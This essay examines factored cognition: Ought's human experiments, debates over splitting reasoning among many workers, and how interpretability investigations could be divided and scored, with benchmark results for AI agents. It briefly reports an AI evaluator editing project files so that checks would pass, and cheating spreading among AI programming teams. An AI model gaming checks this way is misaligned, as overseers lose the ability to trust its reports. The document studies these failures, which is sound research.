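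Christiano responded to the invention problem by proposing to "actually run the experiment". He didn't plan to use Yudkowsky's own example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought other tasks that looked even harder to him were feasible. AI agents have since invented new ways to train models, but each agent could see the whole problem, so their work doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question. Stuhlmüller later acknowledged a related difficulty. His early presentations had shown people splitting up concrete problems such as estimates. For problems far beyond the person in charge, he wrote, people would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry that the workers would be running an intelligent program that somebody else has to find.

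### Did the participants have a fair chance?

Ought's own descriptions suggest that its experiments didn't show that hard thinking cannot be split. At the end of 2018, Ought expected the experiments to remain exploratory for at least a few more months and possibly much longer. Stuhlmüller later explained that they had so far been meant to get good feedback on the set-up, which often changed from week to week, and not to collect data about the question itself. Relay's volunteers averaged fewer than three attempts each, and the film-review arguments were at most two layers deep. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than Wentworth, thought that Relay's players could have done significantly better by designing a method in advance and agreeing to use it.

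Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for the poor results of the later experiments. By October 2019, dozens of people were together spending over 150 hours a week on the judging games, and good strategies still hadn't emerged. The rules kept changing, but anyone who expects splitting to work has to explain why so much practice produced so little. Ought planned to return to single-layer trees and recruited a board of ten academics to review its experiments, which suggests it didn't think it had found the right test yet.

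It is even harder to show that splitting caused the failures. Wentworth relied partly on a Relay participant's account, in which turns lasted about five minutes, the shared notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The official account, which Wentworth thought basically matched this one, gives ten-minute turns, doesn't mention any such player, and describes a chain of three people who reached the answer by building on one another's work. The length of the turns matters a great deal because reading the notes uses up part of each one.

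If the story of the lone solver is true, Relay is weaker evidence that hard thinking can't be split. A puzzle that somebody can solve in one turn doesn't need splitting, and the other players may have failed because they were worse at puzzles. The story fits the view that a problem is easier when one person works on all of it, but a difference in skill could also explain the result.

The film-review experiment is better evidence that splitting caused errors, because quotations misled judges, though their meaning was clear to anyone who had read the whole review. Other errors came from badly chosen claims or poor rebuttals, and Ought had not yet tried the fixes it proposed.

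### A failure that both sides expected

Before anyone had played Relay, Shah wrote down a prediction about a puzzle Buck Shlegeris had used to explain the game. The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. Shlegeris was 75% confident of solving the puzzle alone in five hours. Shah expected the relay to be more than 50 times slower than one person, which meant over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players.

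Shah's rough model implied that a relay would never solve the puzzle unless one of the players was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. Shah distrusted the model because it left out clever strategies that players might develop, but thought those would take a long time to appear. A 45-minute puzzle seemed much more manageable to Shah, who still thought it plausible that the fifth player would read the problem, ignore everyone else's notes and work out the answer. Wentworth later heard that something much like this had happened.

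Shah remained hopeful about factored cognition after Relay, and this was consistent. The effect of a result on someone's opinion depends on how much more likely the result is if the opinion is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})} \times \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fails})}$$

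Suppose someone is 50% confident that splitting would eventually work for AI systems. They think Relay had a 95% chance of a poor result even if splitting would work, and a 99% chance if it wouldn't. Relay's poor result should then lower their confidence to 49%. If they had put the first chance at 40% instead of 95%, their confidence should drop to 29%.

For the same reason, Wentworth deserves only limited credit for predicting the poor results. He says that when he heard about a forthcoming Ought experiment from Christiano in the summer of 2019, he asked what the plan was for when it inevitably failed. (Relay had ended the previous November, so he either meant the judging experiments or misremembered the date.) Since he and Shah both expected poor results, those results do little to settle their disagreement.

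A drawback of Shah's position, however, is that failed experiments teach us very little. In another discussion, someone asked whether the approach could still succeed if nobody ever managed to get people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. The respondent said yes, because a small group of people without additional tricks probably couldn't do it anyway, and added that Ought had chosen tests whose success would support a case for safety, rather than tests whose failure would rule the idea out. That is a reasonable way to look for a breakthrough. But if failures with human participants don't count against the hypothesis, they don't support it either, so support has to come from experiments with AI workers.

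Difficulty alone may be a poor guide to whether a task can be split, so failure on a puzzle doesn't necessarily suggest failure on harder questions. When Shlegeris proposed Relay, he guessed that ten-second turns would make his puzzle impossible and two-week turns would make it much easier. He thought he could build the visible part of an app in ten-minute pieces with less than a twofold slowdown, because each step follows obviously from the last. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French that way, if they could use the internet but no translation tools. A long job with clear steps may therefore split better than a short one whose parts all depend on each other. On this view, open-ended research would also split badly, since nobody knows the steps in advance, but the stomach-ulcer example is more direct evidence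 of that than a failed number puzzle.

### Would AI workers have the same problems?

Shah gave several reasons why a tree of AI workers might do better than a bureaucracy. People in a typical bureaucracy don't share its goals, while copies of one model have less reason to play politics. A bureaucracy would have to train each of its thousands of employees in an elaborate way of working together, while developers who use the same model in every role have to train it only once. The tree could also be far larger than any bureaucracy. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$. Finally, the rules that governments and the public impose on large organisations might not apply to an AI system's internal workings.

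Wentworth accepted the point about preparation, but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and someone should test it on people straight away. The automated researchers that kept raising their scores despite constant restarts are some evidence for Shah's point, since their designers worked out the notes, the forum and the scoring once and every session could use them. Wentworth was less persuaded by the argument about size. Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he thought one could argue for anything by hoping it would suddenly improve at some enormous size.

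Their main disagreement was about shared goals. Wei Dai argued that Wentworth's comparison ignored that the members of human institutions have conflicting interests and are expensive. In the economic theories Dai had studied, most of the inefficiency of firms and markets comes from conflicting interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist at all. Expense matters because an organisation short of coordinators could add more if they cost almost nothing.

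Wentworth had read some of the same economics but drew a different lesson. He thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, which means working out which person or decision was responsible for a success or failure. People whose bonuses depend on the answer have a reason to distort it, but even if everyone is honest, somebody still has to find out what happened. Wentworth had seen start-ups of about twenty people, who mostly shared a goal, run into plenty of coordination problems. Prices help because they provide information as well as incentives.

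Another participant described a shared house whose residents spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Although they all trusted each other to report honestly, the charge still saved a great deal of negotiation, because each person could see from it how much their plans would cost the others.

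Dai answered that finding out such things may take a lot of detailed work, but this needn't matter if labour is free. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. The later experiments with AI teams partly support each of them. Teams of agents crafting objects in Minecraft did far worse than a single agent, even though the agents had no conflicting interests, so the need to coordinate can hurt performance by itself. But the teams had to share a fixed amount of computing power, so the result is little evidence of what happens when extra workers are nearly free.

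Free labour may also create a problem. Wentworth imagined a worker deep in the tree who ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. Suppose each worker can ask ten subquestions and the tree has nine layers below the top question, so there are a billion workers at the bottom. If one in a million of them sends such a message, there are a thousand messages, and each has to get past eight workers to reach the top. A message that each worker forwards a tenth of the time has a one in a hundred million chance of getting there. But if ten of the thousand are so persuasive that workers forward them nine times out of ten, about four of those ten reach the top.

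Nobody in this example has to be dishonest, because persuasive messages are more likely to be passed on through the tree, and a bigger tree contains more of them. Wentworth added that workers modelled on people would inherit human habits such as playing down evidence against their own answers, and that messages which did so would spread further. Shah imagined workers that carry out a task at roughly human level without a person's other wants, but thought producing them was the hard part. Cheating spread in AI programming teams even after a reviewer had rejected it, which suggests that Wentworth's concern isn't limited to people, although those agents were copying a useful trick rather than being persuaded by an argument.

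Wentworth was less pessimistic about copies of himself than about trees. He called HCH "a really terrible way to organize those copies", but expected a group of them to do fine, mainly by forming small teams, talking a lot and using few copies at a time. He would be much more optimistic if they could run experiments, because experiments make persuasive falsehoods easier to catch. Shah also thought that small teams beat individuals. They disagree mostly about whether a very large tree of workers with little shared context would improve on a small team, and no experiment with people has come anywhere near that size.

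### How the experiments ended

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and started building tools. Its January 2020 write-up still described deeper trees as future work, and Ought hoped eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. Ought never announced that factored cognition had failed. Dai asked under Evans's post whether more results were coming, but nobody answered there.

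Ought did not obviously run out of money. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a $1,593,333 grant to Ought in January 2020, the month the film-review results appeared, and describes factored cognition as relevant to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Better language models cannot explain the decision to stop either, because GPT-3 did not come out until the middle of that year. They do help explain why Ought next built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later became a research assistant, and why by 2022 Ought had released a library and tutorial for splitting up tasks among language models.

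Stuhlmüller called Elicit the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants, since models could now do what people had done. To answer a scientific question, Elicit would suggest subquestions, find papers for each, answer each one from the papers' abstracts and summarise the answers. At a public meeting in 2022, Stuhlmüller and Ought's co-founder Jungwon Byun showed how they had divided the job of judging the evidence from randomised trials. This is a far narrower goal than splitting any question, and the pieces weren't yet reliable. About 10% of Elicit's statements about papers misrepresented them, which Stuhlmüller called obviously unacceptable.

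Ought's change of direction is some evidence that the human experiments were going badly, because an organisation whose method clearly worked would have had good reason to scale it up. It is weak evidence that the idea is wrong, because Ought kept the idea and replaced the human workers. Ought also ended the human experiments before anyone had tested deeper trees, better rebuttals or the strategies its staff had planned to devise.

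## The pieces of an interpretability investigation and how each can be scored

Suppose one piece of an interpretability investigation is the claim "this part of the network keeps track of who is speaking". Someone can check this piece independently only if they can say what evidence would count against the claim and collect it without first accepting colleagues' claims about other parts of the network.

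Most investigations of a circuit go through six stages.

| Stage | What a worker needs | What they hand back | Available score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | The model and an idea of what matters | A behaviour and example prompts | How reliably the model shows the behaviour | Whether it is worth explaining |
| Find the components | The prompts, and matching prompts without the answer | A list of components | How much of the behaviour survives without the others | Spare parts that were idle during the test |
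| Describe each one | One component, the prompts and measuring tools | A sentence or two | How well the description predicts the component's activity | Whether that activity affects the output |
| Group them | The descriptions | Groups with a shared job | Agreement with experts, or whether members are interchangeable | Whether the group's description is right |
| Test the account | The whole account | Predictions about new prompts | How many come true | Other accounts that predict the same |
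| Say what it means | The tested account and knowledge of how people use the model | A claim about behaviour | Whether the claim helps anyone predict or change the model | Situations nobody tried |

### Eighteen heads and one missing name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the remaining one. On sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

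That figure shows there is a behaviour to explain, but not that anyone needs the explanation. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, such as this one. The choice of question has the weakest score of any stage, and every later stage depends on it.

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called path patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names and repeated none of them, and they let the replacement reach only one chosen destination. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. When the destination was the model's final answer, replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the model much less sure of "Mary". (Head 9.6 is head 6 in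 layer 9, counting from zero.) They then made those three heads' attention the destination, found four more heads, and traced back from these to the rest.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back at the first and record where it was |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
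| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy as another sign that "John" is repeated |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to, making the model less sure |

This search can be done partly in parallel. Within a round, the result for one head doesn't depend on the result for any other, so 144 workers could test one head each. But the rounds have to happen in order, because nobody can look for what guides the name-movers until someone has found them.

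### Taking parts out

A circuit's basic score is how well the model performs the task when only the circuit is working. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They called this test faithfulness.

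The score depends on what replaces the outputs of the missing heads. Setting them to zero gave erratic results, possibly because later parts of the network rely on a typical value. Averaging them over the Mary-and-John sentences would have removed too little information, since the average would still reflect that some name is repeated. Two careful checkers could therefore score the same list of heads differently unless whoever sets the task specifies the replacement.

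The wrong list of heads can also score better on faithfulness. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative name-movers and some of the others, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Their circuit had 26 heads, the 18 in the table plus eight backup name-movers, which take over when someone disables the regular ones. They noticed the backups only because removing all three name-movers at once lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

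They added two tests to catch such problems. Minimality asks whether each head contributes something, and every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness asks whether the circuit and the full model still match after someone removes the same heads from both. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads from the circuit, then

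$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible sets, so nobody can try them all. Random sets and whole groups gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the entire effect. Anyone can score a proposed circuit for faithfulness in one run, but a checker who wants to know whether the list is complete has to search for the set that breaks it.

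### Predicting a unit's activity

The next step is to describe what each unit does. A description such as "responds to text in Portuguese" can be checked by using it to predict when the unit will be active. One worker writes the description after looking at texts that make the unit active. A second worker, who has never seen the unit's activity, reads the description and some new texts and predicts how active the unit will be on each. The score is how closely these predictions match the measured activity. The second worker doesn't need to know why anyone is studying the unit, and thousands of people or models could do this work at the same time. This makes it closer to Ought's ideal subtask than almost anything in Ought's own experiments.

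A prediction about an attention head can concern what the head writes. If the name-movers copy whatever name they attend to, feeding one a name should make that name a leading candidate for the next word. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples, and the name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The result depends on which texts the checker uses. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a candidate unit whose activity was about 33 on sentences about cats, but also 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters rather than the animal. A test with only cat sentences and unrelated sentences would have given the explanation "cats" a high score. Claude Opus 5, the agent studying the unit, came up with the "Copycat" and "Catalytic" cases itself and rejected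 the unit.

This was one of 20 tasks in a benchmark published in September 2026. The units were features, which are directions in a network's activity. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick them out because only a few are active at a time. Each agent received a concept and had to find the best match among 131,072 features of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT by writing texts and measuring how the features responded. Tan and colleagues scored the agent's choice on texts it hadn't seen.

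They used three scores. Prominence compares how highly the feature ranks among all active features with the rank of a reference feature chosen by experts, which gets 100. Separation is based on the chance that the feature is more active on a text with the concept than on one without it. With eight suitable texts and twelve controls there are 96 pairs to compare, and a feature that gets 93 of them right scores

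$$100 \times \left(2 \times \frac{93}{96} - 1\right) = 93.75,$$

while one that guesses scores about zero. Steering measures how much the model's replies move towards the concept when someone adds the feature to the model's activity.

| | Prominence | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reference features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
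| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest of ten) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that are active on the right texts, but about half as good at finding features that change what the model writes. Tan and colleagues treat this as a gap in ability. The set-up may explain part of it, because the agents' tool showed feature activity but didn't let them try steering, and some of the reference features came from public collections of features already known to steer well.

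A single choice can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature with perfect separation that steered slightly better than the experts' feature, but its prominence was 3.97, meaning it ranked about 49 times lower on average. A feature can also get a high steering score while garbling more of the output. Kimi K3's choice for property listings steered more strongly than a narrower alternative but raised the share of garbled outputs from 32.5% to 52.5%.

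Misreading a result was a common cause of failure. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible matching texts in three languages, then chose a feature that was more active on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). A second worker checking the same three numbers could have caught this error in seconds.

The score also depends on who reads the description. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of ordinary statistical models by having a language model answer questions from the description alone. Given a simple equation, the language model could predict outputs but couldn't work out which input would produce a given output, although the equation contained all the information it needed. A low score may therefore mean that the description is wrong, or only that this reader couldn't use it.

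### One agent per component

The most direct way to apply factored cognition to interpretability is to give each component to a separate worker. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI agents, using six circuits that people had already explained in published papers, including the one for Mary and John. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components, so it didn't have to find the circuit, and it studied them one at a time.

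For each component, the agent started with 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It could look up where a head attends, patch its output, or use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely. After every round of results, the agent wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them, often using prompts it wrote itself. A separate call to Claude then used the finished descriptions to group the components, without running more experiments. Across three runs on all six circuits, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each component.

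Another model, GPT-5, scored each description by matching it to the closest one that the human researchers had published for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues also measured how well the agent's groups agreed with the published groups. As a baseline, they gave Claude a fixed set of measurements for each component and had it write a description in a single pass, without being able to run further experiments.

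The agent came fairly close to the published answers but, on average, did no better than the single pass. Choosing one's own experiments may be of little use in this kind of work, but Haklay and colleagues examined the scoring and found reasons to doubt that it could have detected an advantage.

The published answers were not always right. The original researchers had called head 2.6 a previous-token head in the version of the Mary-and-John circuit found in another model, Pythia-160M. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues measured the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token (roughly, the previous word) in only 42%. The label may still fit the sentences it was invented for, but an agent that reported what it saw would have lost marks. Haklay and colleagues found similar mismatches among heads that were supposed to fetch the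 contents of a box in prompts such as "Box F contains the". Wang and colleagues also listed checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they hadn't had time to run, so we shouldn't expect such papers to work as answer keys.

The score also didn't measure how the agent reached its answer. When the agent studied head 9.9, it tested whether the head works with verbs other than "gave", with three people instead of two, and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head responds to human names but not to companies. The single-pass system couldn't have found this, but the agent got no credit for it because the published description doesn't mention it.

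A worker who studies a component in isolation can also misdescribe what it does, as with head 9.9. The agent described the head as identifying the person who hasn't acted. According to Wang and colleagues, it only copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads keep it from attending to "John". The two accounts look almost the same from the head's own behaviour, and a judge choosing from six descriptions would probably match both to "name-mover".

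Workers could give some answers without investigating. In the published account of a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the components fall into two groups. One contains all eight attention heads and the other contains all four components of another type, so a worker who knows only a component's type knows its group.

Claude had also memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to list the heads from memory, it put at least 16 of the 18 in the right groups and added two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit, though it credited the work to the wrong laboratory. During the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it had memorised the circuit. Claude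 said it didn't know the published findings on the circuit about boxes, but it guessed something close to them.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much their Claude agent relied on memory by mixing its measurements with shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. An agent working purely from memory would have done equally well with only shuffled results, so the measurements did affect Claude's answers. When a smaller share of the results was shuffled, Claude may have stayed accurate by remembering the answer or by picking out a strong pattern despite the noise.

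### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change what the model predicts. They swapped the part of each head that decides where it attends, then separately the part that decides what it writes, and measured how far the model's predictions moved on 40 examples. The distance between two heads is the average of the two shifts:

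$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{where}} + d_{\text{what}}\right).$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A head at a distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.3 from the next scores 0.33. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads.

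| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: average (best) | Single pass: average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes and their contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

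Every grouping beat random assignment, so the score measures something real. The work is also very easy to split up, because 18 heads form 153 pairs and anyone can measure one pair without knowing what the heads do. But the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21 out of a possible 1. Either heads with the same function are only loosely interchangeable or the experts' groups aren't very good, and the score can't show which. Its agreement with the published groupings was strong for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small (a rank correlation of 0.74) but almost absent in Pythia-160M (0.03).

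The method covers only attention heads, and it checks how heads are grouped but not how the groups are described. Someone could group the three name-mover heads correctly, describe them as detecting punctuation, and receive full marks. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems they found.

### Circuits with a known answer

Another way around unreliable answer keys is to use networks whose workings are known in advance. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow specific short programs, such as one that tracks the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Because the programs are known, the job of each of the 163 components is known too. No paper describes these circuits one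 by one, so an agent is much less likely to have memorised them.

Their agent also studied one component at a time. It observed the component, proposed a role for it, tested the proposal by intervening, and tried again up to three times if the test contradicted the proposal. Afterwards it gave each component one of five labels and wrote a sentence about it, then worked out what the whole circuit does.

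| | Correct label | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Circuit's task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest to score and the least informative. An agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got 67% right even though most of its descriptions were wrong. An agent can sometimes identify the circuit's task from the example inputs and outputs alone, although this sounds harder than labeling components. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as their agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15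 cases and never loaded the network in four.

Testing was the weak step. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but their plans for testing those roles were less sound. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't get its code to run. A supervisor could have one model design the test and another write the code, though Khan and colleagues didn't try this.

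They also gave the three stronger models a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and six of GPT-5.4's. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong, because it treated evidence that a component was related to the answer as proof that the component helped produce it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that scores on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

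### From the circuit to the model's behaviour

An explanation of a circuit should predict results that researchers didn't use to develop the explanation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model made this error only 0.4% of the time, so the added length wasn't responsible.

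A prediction like this is an excellent independently checkable piece, because anyone with the model can test it in a few minutes without knowing about attention heads. But because the test doesn't examine the heads, it is limited evidence for the circuit. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, and the rule "discard the repeated name" predicts the confusion whichever heads carry it out. They also found that some heads behaved in the new sentences in ways their analysis hadn't covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tests the same circuit on other prompt formats, notes that little earlier work had tested circuits on formats other than the ones used to find them.

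The last stage, explaining what the finding means for how the model behaves in use, has produced the fewest results. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* cites a complaint that few findings have led to better models. A natural way to score this stage would be to test whether an investigator who has the interpretability results does better than one who can only talk to the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that current tools for looking inside a model give AI investigators no clear gain.

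### Marking finished research item by item

Another option is to divide up the marking after the research is finished. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and marked the attempts against 8,316 yes-or-no items, about 416 per paper. One of the papers is an interpretability study of how training makes a model less toxic. The items form a tree much like a decomposition tree. It starts from "the core contributions have been reproduced" and branches until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in less than fifteen minutes, the same limit that Ought had in mind for its workers.

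Some items cover whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each branch's score is a weighted average of the items below it, which is far more lenient than Ought's weakest-link rule. Suppose the code counts for 40% of an experiment, running it for 30%, and matching the result for 30%. An attempt with correct code that runs but gives the wrong result scores 70%, although it has failed to reproduce the finding. This scoring is useful for measuring progress but could mislead someone deciding whether to believe a result.

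Each item can be checked separately, but checking it requires context from outside the item. An AI judge marked one item at a time, after reading the paper, the full list of items and the ten most relevant files. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of human experts, scoring 0.83 where random marking scores 0.49. Judging cost about $66 per attempt, while an expert needed tens of hours.

Writing the items took the most work. Each list took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's original authors, who knew which results mattered and what a correct one looked like. In an open-ended investigation, nobody knows either of these things yet. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) generates the lists automatically, which saves labour, but each list is still based on a finished paper.

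Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, avoided this requirement by asking three questions that apply to any interpretability project: whether the code runs, whether the conclusions follow from the numbers, and whether the finding holds in another model. Their AI evaluator, which could both read the report and run the code, answered these questions for 30 projects. Ten of the projects were open-ended investigations that had no known answer and were carried out by AI agents.

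In one project, an agent studied the Mary-and-John circuit and wrote that its results strongly supported the published account. But in its own test, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. In another project, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. A reader can spot either error by comparing the sentence with the number beside it, without knowing about the wider investigation. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could only read.

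These figures are based on the judgments of three experts, one per project, all members of the research team. In early runs the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, which shows that agents may game a score even when marking work that isn't their own. The experts were better than the evaluator at noticing when a claim was broader than its evidence. In a project on how models handle several languages, the expert saw that a figure presented as an average over the whole task came from translation alone.

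## Whether checked pieces add up to a trustworthy explanation

Suppose an organiser gives each component of a network to a different worker, has someone check every finding, and then puts the findings together. To trust the result, the organiser has to believe four things:

1. The network has parts that people can study apart from the rest.
2. A checker can score each finding without relying on the others.
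3. Correct findings combine into a correct account of the network.
4. Combining them doesn't require an agent that works on the problem for a long time.

The last item is included because people wanted to split up thinking partly to avoid relying on such an agent. If it still takes a month to integrate the pieces after they have all passed their checks, somebody has to supervise that work, and the checks on the pieces won't help much.

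### Parts that stand in for one another

Simon's condition for studying parts separately was that they interact only weakly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured such interactions in a 7-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Then they replaced one attention layer's output (that of all the attention heads at one depth) with its output on other prompts. In the cases they describe in detail, most later attention layers hardly changed, which comes close to meeting Simon's condition.

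After a layer was removed, one later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, and layers of another type, which normally suppress the leading answer, did so less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of what the removal had taken away. Measuring a layer there by how much its removal weakens the answer would therefore capture only about 30% of its contribution.

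The Mary-and-John circuit is an extreme case, since removing all three name-movers lowered performance by only 5%. The backup heads explain part of this recovery. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes another 39% of it to the two negative name-movers, which suppress the right name less once the name-movers stop promoting it. A head's behavior therefore depends on which other heads are working.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next word, but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied so much from word to word that no simple correction would work, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30%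 of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the network's activity just before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, without involving any backup component.

Redundancy means that more tests are needed. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so testing them one at a time takes 144 removals, but there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Workers could run these tests in parallel too. But if either of two heads is enough for the task, workers who each test one of them will honestly report that it doesn't matter. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to circuit-finding, because a few components matter so much more than the others that they stand out even after most of their effect has been repaired. Components of borderline importance may still be misclassified. So people can study a network's main parts separately,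 but a finding that a part is unimportant always depends partly on the rest of the network.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Redundancy also lets two contradictory accounts get perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1. To test a proposed circuit, an investigator sets everything outside it to 0 and compares the outputs. The table shows what happens when the input is 1.

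| | Output | Output after setting A to 0 | Output after setting B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

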